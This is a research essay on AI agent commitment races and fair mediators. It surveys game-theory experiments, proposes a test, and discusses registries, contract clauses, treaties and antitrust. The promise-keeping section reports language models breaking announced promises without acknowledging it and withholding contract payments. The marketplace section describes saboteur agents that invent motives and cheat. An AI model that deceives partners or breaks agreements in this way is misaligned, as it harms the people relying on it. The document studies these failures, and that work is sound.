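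Agents also did better when they committed for longer. In a ten-turn version of the shared project, where contributions compounded from turn to turn, three agents averaged a reward of 0.478 when they could leave the improved mediator after any turn and 0.986 when joining lasted all ten turns. A two-step game helps explain the difference. If both agents cooperate, one of them loses 1 in the first step and gains 2 in the second. That agent joined in the first step about 1 percent of the time when it could decide at each step, and 99 percent of the time when one decision covered both steps. An agent that would win today's race might similarly accept a mediator that also covers races it would lose.

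Agents can also learn to bind themselves without a mediator that acts for them. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents trained with the device described earlier, which binds them to a joint plan only if all accept it. They learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a 16-step grid game where agents with Ivanov and colleagues' mediator did not. In another game, one agent could give up 1 to give the other 2, so no single-round deal benefited both. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns giving, earning each 0.5 per round instead of 0. Agents that face the same 100-unit dispute repeatedly could also take turns demanding 60, but neither agent in this experiment could lock in a demand first.

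### Language models that choose their own mediator

Language models can read a mediator's rules instead of learning them by trial and error. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player shared project. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns more. In the last game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

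Before each game, every model proposed a mediator, and the models voted on which proposals they would accept. Each model then saw the winning mediator's rules and chose whether to delegate to it. In the table, 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated.

| What the models could use | Average over all match-ups | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
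| A mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts that pay players for their actions | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The selection step simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn the most. Models that rarely delegated lost most of their users, so mediation reached 1.000.

At first, mediators scored lower on average than contracts because two weaker models often failed to delegate. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87 with a mediator, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that GPT-4o often focused on its uncertainty about the other players or on the value of exploring. Sometimes it recognised that delegating was at least as good whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability can help when opponents exploit predictable players, but here it only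 lowered GPT-4o's score. The models also differed in how well they designed mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the investment game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made joint delegation an equilibrium. In the other two games the rate was about 22 percentage points lower, because two models in each game tended to propose mediators that didn't work.

In every game except the shared project, at least one proposed mediator received every player's vote 70 to 90 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that agents would avoid a race over which mediator to use. Full cooperation gives all players equal payoffs in each of the four games, so the players had little reason to prefer different mediators. In a commitment race they could have such a reason, because A could propose a coin that favours A.

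The results for contracts suggest how such a dispute might go, since getting everyone to cooperate didn't ensure that they shared the proceeds evenly. Because contracts let players pay each other, a model could earn more than full cooperation would have given it. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, while Claude averaged 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues judged that Claude was sometimes overly nice.

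### A marketplace with saboteurs

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) gave agents many more chances to use a mediator. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3 traded for 200 rounds. Each could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, and a trading partner could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Agents could send messages and remembered how their partners had behaved. Four saboteurs joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight after round 150.

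As in the previous experiment, agents proposed and voted on a mediator. They then decided trade by trade whether to use it. If both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. The honest agents earned 1,556 units of utility each over the 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 when they could only send messages. They used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen think having the mediator available deterred cheating. Agents may also have traded directly only with partners who had good records.

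Agents earned 1,130 with contracts, less than with no formal mechanism. A contract had to be proposed, reviewed and signed, while delegating to a mediator took one action. Agents also broke 21.3 percent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty. Sign-up time matters even more in a commitment race, because one agent could lock in a demand while the other is still reviewing the mediator's terms.

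Ng and Shen then tried to break the mediator with language-model saboteurs, testing six versions of their prompt. The most damaging version used two tactics. The saboteurs mentioned real trades to an agent and made up motives for them, such as a partner saving its best offers for someone else. The agent could check that a trade had happened but not why. The saboteurs also flooded agents with attractive offers they planned to cheat on. These tactics cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3 percent, to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, the number of trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 percent.

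Each condition had only one run, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference was luck. The first version of the saboteur prompt raised honest agents' earnings by 14 percent, a larger change than the worst attack caused. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra opportunities to trade that these clumsy saboteurs provided, but chance could be part of it. The mediator's 29 percent lead over messages alone is about twice as large as either change, so it is more convincing than the measured damage from the attacks, but it comes from a single model in a market where delegating cost honest agents nothing.

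### Whether models keep promises and contracts

Mediators would matter less if agents reliably kept their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public promise in each of six one-shot games, showed them what the other players had promised, and let them choose their actions in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. Because the researchers assigned the promises, the models may have been more likely to break them than promises they had chosen themselves.

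*When Agents Lie* found that models also break promises they make themselves. Of its games, the Volunteer's Dilemma is closest to a commitment race. Unless someone accepts a loss, everyone suffers a larger one, so each player wants another to give way. In this game, GPT agents broke their announcements 29.2 percent of the time on average, Claude agents 61.9 percent and Llama agents 65.7 percent. The rate for GPT agents rose from 10 percent in the first round to 33 percent in the last.

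Signing a contract doesn't solve the problem if nobody enforces it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts over eleven simulated weeks. The other party was a program that kept its side of the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, usually because it withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods. Making the contracts easier to fulfil didn't help. Telling models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, could reduce the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the models then earned less.

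A mediator should therefore control the outcome or hold a deposit, not just collect signatures. Wyse and colleagues tested contracts enforced by a program or another language model, in a game where two players trade coloured chips to cross a board. The models agreed to a contract 86 percent of the time. On boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, some contracts specified which squares each player would supply chips for. With these contracts, the player who needed help earned 68 percent more than without a contract, and the other player earned about the same.

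Of these experiments, this one comes closest to offering a binding agreement to an agent that already has an advantage. The stronger player could sign because it lost little by doing so, but a fast agent that accepted a fair coin flip might lose a lot. The models may also sign too readily, and a more careful negotiator in the stronger position would have asked for something in return. When the contracts could transfer points instead, stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers finished 7.4 points ahead on average.

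### Where the evidence stops

In the mediator experiments, an agent that delegates avoids mutual defection by giving up a chance to exploit others that it can't count on. The faster agent in a commitment race would have to give up a share that it can expect to win, and none of these experiments shows whether it would do so.

Language models sometimes attack early. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026), pairs of agents running on the same model chose each period between doing nothing and attacking, which ended the game. Of 80 games, 65 percent ended in an attack, almost always in the first period. When the agents could exchange public messages, the figure fell to 42.5 percent. When they knew that the game would last ten periods, every game ended in an attack. However, the payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent that expects an attack does best to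 attack too, whereas B in a commitment race does best to give way.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes Snowdrift, a game in which players rank the four outcomes in the same order as in the 100-unit example. The agents play ten rounds and can send messages before each one, but the messages aren't binding and there is no mediator.

| Experiment | Mediator or binding agreement | Could an agent lock a choice first? | Was giving way better than a clash? |
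|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | A learned mediator | No | No |
| *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* | A plan that binds if all accept | No | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | A mediator designed by the models | No | No |
| Ng and Shen | A mediator for each trade | No | No |
| Wyse and colleagues | Enforced contracts | No | For the weaker player |
| Chupilkin | None | An attack, which ended the game | No |
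| *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | None | No | Yes, in Snowdrift |

The demand games and games of Chicken discussed under sealed submission also had neither a lock nor a mediator.

### A test of the race itself

A test needs a benefit from locking in a demand early, a delay before the other side can verify the lock, and one agent that is usually faster. The version below uses demands of 80 and 20 because, with demands of 60 and 40, a slightly slower agent may do better by not racing, and there would then be no race for the mediator to prevent.

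1. A referee program tells both agents the payoffs, how much faster one of them is, and how long verification takes.
2. Each agent privately accepts or refuses a mediator. If both accept, the mediator flips a fair coin, demands 80 for the winner and 20 for the loser, and the round ends.
3. Otherwise each agent may send out a locking program. The program picks a random moment in a ten-minute window and locks a demand for 80, unless it has already verified that the other side has locked, in which case it demands 20. The slower agent's window opens later.
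4. An agent that sent no program sees whether the other has locked and then chooses its demand.

The referee should simulate the clock so that a model's response time doesn't affect the result. It must also enforce every lock itself, because models often break promises. The table shows what happens if both agents send a locking program. The head start is how much earlier the faster agent's window opens.

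| Head start | Time to verify a lock | Clash rate | Faster agent's average | Slower agent's average | Should the faster agent accept a fair coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 19% | 40.5 | 40.5 | Yes |
| 2 minutes | None | 0% | 60.8 | 39.2 | No |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 16% | 52.5 | 31.5 | No |
| 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 32% | 43.6 | 24.4 | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 10% | 67.2 | 22.8 | No |

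In every row, sending a program is worth more than the 20 an agent gets by letting the other lock unopposed. A fair coin is worth 50, so a self-interested faster agent should accept it only when racing is worth less than 50. The two rows with a two-minute head start and some delay are the most informative pair, because the agents' speeds are the same in both but doubling the verification time should make the faster agent accept the coin instead of refusing it. If acceptance rates are the same in both rows, the agents aren't weighing the risk of a clash.

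The referee should record at least four things:

- **Clash rate.** This should cover every pair, including those that refuse the mediator, and the referee should compare it with rounds that have no mediator. With a two-minute head start and a one-minute delay, if slower agents always accept and faster ones accept 40 percent of the time, clashes fall only from 16 to 9.6 percent.
- **Uptake by the faster agent.** An overall acceptance rate could look high just because slower agents accept.
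- **Size of demands.** In a second version, agents could lock any demand from 50 to 90, which would show whether a softer settlement rule makes them ask for more.
- **Outside commitments.** Some rounds should let agents send a locking program before the mediator's invitation arrives, or after accepting it.

With 400 independent rounds per condition, a measured acceptance rate would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true one. The description of the game should vary across rounds, since a model may respond to the wording of a single prompt rather than to the payoffs. The pairs should include copies of the same model as well as different models.

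If a faster agent accepts a fair coin flip when racing is worth 67.2, it might value equal treatment, or it might have misjudged the race. Asking it to estimate its payoff from racing before it answers would help distinguish these explanations. Some rounds should also include a mediator that gives the agent only 20, because a model that accepts that offer would probably accept almost any offer.

Other rounds could change the mediator's terms. With a two-minute head start and a one-minute delay, a coin that favours the faster agent 60 percent of the time gives it 56 and the slower agent 44, so both do better than by racing. A self-interested faster agent should refuse the fair coin and accept this one. Another mediator could act for an agent that joins alone and demand 80 for it 40 percent of the time. With this mediator, an agent that hasn't locked does better by joining than by staying out.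 This round would test whether the faster agent joins or hurries to lock before the other can delegate.

The test should also check how the successful strategies fare over time. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, selection made cooperation through a mediator more common, but in a commitment race it could make it less common. Suppose each agent is the faster one in half of its disputes, with the payoffs in the last row of the table. An agent can accept the mediator every time, or only when it is slower.

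| | B always accepts | B accepts only when slower |
|---|---|---|
| **A always accepts** | 50, 50 | 36.4, 58.6 |
| **A accepts only when slower** | 58.6, 36.4 | 45, 45 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns more by refusing whenever it is faster. Selection would therefore favour agents that refuse, and they would end up with 45 instead of 50. A longer commitment might prevent this, as it did in Ivanov and colleagues' two-step game. If agents had to accept or refuse for the next ten disputes before learning who would be faster in each, accepting would be worth 50 per dispute and refusing 45. The referee should run this version with speeds that change between disputes and with speeds that stay fixed, because an agent that knows it will be faster all ten times still expects 67.2 from refusing.

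## Installing a mediator before AI agents can commit alone

An agent that knows it will win a commitment race has little reason to accept a fair mediator, so the easiest time to agree on one is before anyone can tell whose agents will be faster or stronger. Unfortunately, that is also when people know least about what the mediator's rules should be, and an early mistake may be hard to undo.

### What each side gains by agreeing early

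Suppose A and B are equally likely to turn out to be the faster agent, and the faster one locks in its demand first 90 percent of the time. Racing carries a 5 percent risk of a clash, which leaves both with nothing. The table compares racing with a mediator that flips a fair coin.

| | Average payoff before anyone knows who is faster | Faster agent, once known | Slower agent, once known |
|---|---|---|---|
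| Race with demands of 60 and 40 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 39.9 |
| Race with demands of 80 and 20 | 47.5 | 70.3 | 24.7 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Before the agents can commit alone, each gains 2.5 units by joining the mediator. Once they can, the faster agent would give up 5.1 units by joining, or 20.3 with the more extreme demands, so it objects. If there is no risk of a clash and each agent is equally likely to win the race, the race and the mediator's coin flip are both worth 50 units, so neither agent loses by joining. Without that risk, an agent that is certain to lock in a demand for 60 first gives up 10 units by joining.

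The opportunity to install a mediator closes gradually. With a 5 percent risk of a clash, an agent still prefers the coin until its chance of locking first exceeds 63 percent. With demands of 80 and 20, the limit is only 54 percent, so slight evidence about who will be faster can end the agreement when the stakes are high.

Risk-averse parties have longer to install a mediator. Forethought imagines two great powers that each control 10 units of resources. A power that won decisively would control 10,000 units, and the other would be left with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, it would value an even chance of winning the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Both would accept the equal split unless one had more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

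An agent with the same attitude to risk would prefer a guaranteed 50 units to a race in which the first agent gets 80 and the other gets 20, unless its chance of being first exceeded 66 percent. This holds even if a clash were impossible. A coin flip between 80 and 20 would appeal to it less than the guaranteed 50, because the coin flip is also a gamble. A mediator with risk-averse clients should therefore divide the units evenly if it can.

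### Whether developers would agree where agents would not

Agents that can already bind themselves may prefer not to look at each other's commitments, because the other side can penalise them for looking. DiGiovanni suggests that the people who build the agents might still have an incentive to coordinate, following an argument Stefan Torges set out in 2021 for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Torges argues that developers don't know what their future systems will value, which bargaining rule would suit those systems or how any arrangement will turn out, so the possible rules look about equally good to them. They are much surer that a catastrophic conflict would be bad. People also tend to fear losses more than they value gains, so they care more about avoiding a disaster than winning a larger share. And negotiators who can't see the full range of possible deals have to explore it together instead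 of going straight to fighting over who gets the best deal.

In the dispute over mediators X and Y, the agents lose less when their developers are less sure which mediator favours them. One mediator gives A 55 units and B 45, and the other does the reverse. When both agents knew which mediator favoured them, each insisted on its favourite half the time and lost 2.5 units on average. If A's developer is only 80 percent sure that X will favour A, and B's developer is 80 percent sure that Y will favour B, each developer values its favourite at 53 units and the other mediator at 47. In the mixed equilibrium, each then insists 30 percent of the time and loses 0.9 units on average. If both were completely unsure, they would value the mediators equally and have no reason to insist on either.

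But developers can race too. In Torges's model, developers who have a favourite rule are almost sure to coordinate only if one is clearly ahead and the other adapts to it. In a close race, each may fix its choice before seeing the other's. Torges considers requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones, so that later systems would fit in with earlier ones, but warns that this could make developers hurry to deploy first.

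There is some evidence of this pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The statement was about the pace of research, but a developer that stops its agents from making binding commitments also gives up an advantage that rivals may keep.

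Torges expects agreements on compatible rules to be largely self-enforcing, since neither developer gains by switching to a rule that the other doesn't use. This is true of the choice between X and Y but not of the promise to use a mediator at all, because once A turns out to be faster, it gains by locking in a demand outside the mediator. Developers who agree early therefore still need something to hold them to the agreement.

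### Restricting self-binding

A developer could train its agents not to lock in demands by themselves, and not to deploy subagents or smart contracts that do so. It could put the same restriction in its model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave.

The developer must also decide which opponents the restriction covers. Suppose equally fast agents meet at random and each demands 60 or 40. A race between two of them carries a 20 percent risk of a clash, so it is worth 40 to each on average. Two restricted agents use a mediator and get 50 each. If the restriction applies against everyone, an unrestricted agent can always lock in 60 against a restricted one. If it applies only between restricted agents, they can still race against unrestricted ones.

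| Share of agents under the restriction | Restricted agent's average | Unrestricted agent's average if the restriction applies against everyone | Unrestricted agent's average if it applies only between restricted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| 90% | 49 | 58 | 40 |

Adopting a restriction is worthwhile at every stage if it applies only between agents that share it. If it applies against everyone, developers gain by ignoring it, and they gain more as others adopt it. The difference is greater with demands of 80 and 20, because an agent that could never lock would get 20 from an unrestricted opponent instead of the 40 it could expect from racing.

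Agents under the narrower restriction can still race, so they keep clashing with outsiders until most agents have joined. Each agent must also find out whether its opponent is under the restriction before either commits.

### A registry and other infrastructure

Agents could check a shared registry to see which others accept the restriction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) proposes agent infrastructure, meaning systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact. It includes IDs for individual agents, certificates of their properties and links to a person or company that can answer for them. A registry built from these parts could also list who is responsible for each agent. It should include each agent's subagents, because an agent could otherwise launch an unlisted one to lock in its demand. It shouldn't list demands, because agents would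 then have to worry about the penalty for looking.

A registry can't keep a restriction in place by itself. Chan and colleagues point out that if a commitment depends on changing an agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the user can shut the agent down. A user who dislikes a restriction can also switch to an unrestricted model.

They also suggest that society could delay infrastructure for abilities that are still far off, and that commitment devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. This advice is risky for a mediator, because by the time agents can do these things well, their owners may know whose agent is faster.

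Chan and colleagues want commitment devices because they help agents cooperate, but a device that lets one agent bind itself also makes a commitment race possible. To reduce that risk, whoever builds the device could make every commitment on it pass through a mediator from the start. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which would let an operator void or undo an agent's action. If a platform could void any demand locked within the past hour, an opponent would have no reason to give way during that hour. The lock would resemble a tentative commitment under the Boomerang protocol.

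Current protocols do much less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists several. A2A, a standard for communicating and coordinating tasks between agents, reached version 1.0 in a March 2026 release by the Linux Foundation. Under MCP, another standard, one agent can call another as a tool, and Google's AP2 covers payments. A mediator could use all of these functions, but none of them involves holding sealed demands or settling clashes. The survey also concludes that existing protocols and products leave a gap in legal attribution, the question of whose act an agent's act is in law. A mediator that caught an agent making an outside commitment might not know whom to fine.

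A2A would be a natural place to add a mediator, since Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to spread more easily through existing networks. They also suggest that communication protocols could signal or carry out commitments. Without a mediator, that feature would make it easier for A to show B that it has locked in 60.

Work on the developers' side is at an early stage. DiGiovanni has proposed writing impartiality into a model specification. In February 2026 researchers held a workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements more likely, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). They have since begun testing whether models make commitments that unwisely rule these improvements out, but the group says very limited capacity is holding the work back.

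### Default clauses

Marketplaces, cloud providers and companies that use agents could add a clause to their ordinary contracts that sends any dispute between the parties' agents to a named mediator unless both parties opt out. Because everyone signs the clause, neither side has to look weak by proposing a mediator. A court's default settlement escrow has the same advantage.

A clause can also recover some of the uncertainty that makes early agreement easy. Two companies that sign a contract in January don't know what their agents will dispute in June, or which agent will be faster in that dispute, so they can agree to a fair coin flip even if both already have agents that can lock in demands. This works poorly if one company's agents are faster at everything, since that company would expect to win most races and would ask for better terms.

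Courts can enforce such clauses between companies, but they help less when an agent's owner is anonymous or a foreign government, or when the dispute ends in something a court can't reverse.

### Agreements between states

States have no court above them that can compel them to keep an agreement. Forethought describes some ways they might enforce one anyway:

- Two powers could grow in step, each watching the other, so that neither could gain a decisive lead by cheating once.
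- Each could hand its response to AI systems that would punish violations even when punishing no longer served any purpose.
- They could jointly build an enforcer that neither controls.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work, but notes that an early agreement would have to rely on fairly untested mechanisms.

An AI system that must punish treaty violations is itself a locked commitment, so the technology that would make an early treaty binding is much the same as the technology that starts the race. If the powers wait until it works, each may use it to lock in its own demands. An agreement made before then must rely on weaker methods, such as inspections and small steps that each side can check.

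A joint enforcer might ease this problem if it were the first system able to bind itself and could do so only to enforce the mediator's results. It would also become a valuable target for attack. Forethought argues that an AI-controlled enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, but the attacks on secure hardware described earlier are a reason not to assume this.

### Whether rival companies may lawfully agree

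An agreement between developers may run into antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own.

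An agreement to use a mediator differs from the alleged slowdown because a mediator doesn't slow anyone's research. The legal risk probably depends on what the agents are dividing. If A and B work for rival sellers and the 100 units are customers, a mediator that gives each side half would split a market between competitors, which antitrust law treats very harshly. If they are dividing time on a computing cluster that both companies already share, the risk is much smaller.

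A developer can restrict its own agents without consulting anyone. But if it announces that it will adopt a mediator as soon as its rivals do, and they all welcome the idea, plaintiffs could cite these statements as evidence of an agreement, as they did in September. Conditional commitments work well between agents, but they could therefore be legally awkward between the agents' developers.

Some cooperation may be possible without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, through existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows competitors to cooperate on safety or whether regulators need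 to give clearer guidance.

In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

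Developers who want a common mediator would therefore be wise to work through a standards body with open membership and a published rule that does not cover prices, customers or the pace of research. They should take legal advice first, since the September suit offers only indirect guidance on mediators.

### What can go wrong with an early rule

Developers' ignorance makes them willing to agree but also likely to choose a crude rule. Kokotajlo warned in *The Commitment Races problem* that commitments made too soon can be disastrous, and that now may be too soon.

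A bad rule can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of BGP, the protocol that directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and nobody can check the claim. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version because much of the benefit comes only after enough others have switched. A widely used mediator with a leak or an unfair settlement rule could survive for the same reason.

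An early rule could also prevent safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave every side at least as well off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but thinks that earlier AIs or people could close off the option by mistake. For example, a mediator that accepts only a number can't receive a program that offers to replace a war with a simulated one. A model specification that forbids an agent to accept anything except the mediator's award would also block such an offer.

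Mediators might also leave the improvements possible but remove the other side's reason to agree to them. The existing proofs assume that agents commit independently, and DiGiovanni is still studying what changes when one agent commits first and the other sees it. A mediator could create that situation by publishing a client's commitment to fight.

Waiting is also risky, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore less a case for delay than for leaving room for surrogate goals and other improvements before the mediator accepts binding demands.

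Forethought reaches a similarly mixed verdict on early agreements in general. It thinks that some are worth enabling, and is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between great powers, though it considers such deals the least tractable. Its main worry is that people will make enormous decisions before they are wise enough. It suggests several safeguards that a mediator could borrow, each with a drawback:

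- **A cap.** People might stake no more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A mediator could start with small disputes, but would then miss the large ones where a clash does the most harm.
- **A review date.** The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. If one side is stronger when the review comes, it will ask for more, and both may race beforehand to be that side.
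- **A way to void the agreement.** An AI model chosen in advance could cancel terms that were foolish given what people knew when they signed. It would have to refuse parties who merely regret losing the coin flip, or every loser would apply.

The rules could also require a delay before any amendment takes effect. If an amendment applies only to disputes that begin at least a year later, members voting on it may again be unsure whom it will favour. The delay must be long enough for agents' relative speeds to change, so it would help little if one developer had a lasting lead.

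### A checklist for judging a deployment

The questions below apply to any mediator that is already running or about to start. The first three are about who can still commit outside it, the next three are about what it does when one side is absent, and the rest are about how its rules can change.

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can a member lock in a demand elsewhere and show it to its opponent? | The mediator confines agents while they bargain, or holds a deposit large enough to deter locks even though it misses some | Members only promise not to |
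| Does the restriction cover subagents and successors? | The registry lists them, and a known owner answers for them | A member can launch an unlisted one |
| How must members treat agents that haven't joined? | They may still defend themselves by locking | They must always give way |
| What does the mediator do for a client whose opponent stays out? | It fights often enough, by a published rule, that staying out doesn't pay | It always yields, or decides case by case |
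| What if the opponent locked in its demand before the rule existed? | The rule treats such locks separately and has a fixed cut-off date | Any locked agent gets an exception |
| What if the opponent uses a different mediator? | The two mediators share a settlement rule | Each treats the other's client as an outsider |
| Who can change the rules, and when do changes apply? | Members follow a fixed procedure, and changes apply only to later disputes | The operator can change them during a dispute |
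| How quickly can a member leave? | It must give notice, and its pending disputes stay with the mediator | It can leave on learning that it is faster |
| Can agents agree on a less harmful way to clash? | The mediator accepts conditional fallbacks and surrogate goals | It accepts only a number |

For example, a marketplace might require every seller's agent to use its mediator, hold a deposit from each, and publish a rule that the mediator fights one time in five when only one side is its client. If agents can leave without notice, a seller that finds it is faster than its opponent can withdraw its deposit, lock in a demand for 60 and show the opponent the lock. The marketplace could prevent this by requiring 30 days' notice and keeping the deposit until every dispute that began before the notice expires is over. It would still have to check whether agents the seller runs under other names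 could make the same threat.
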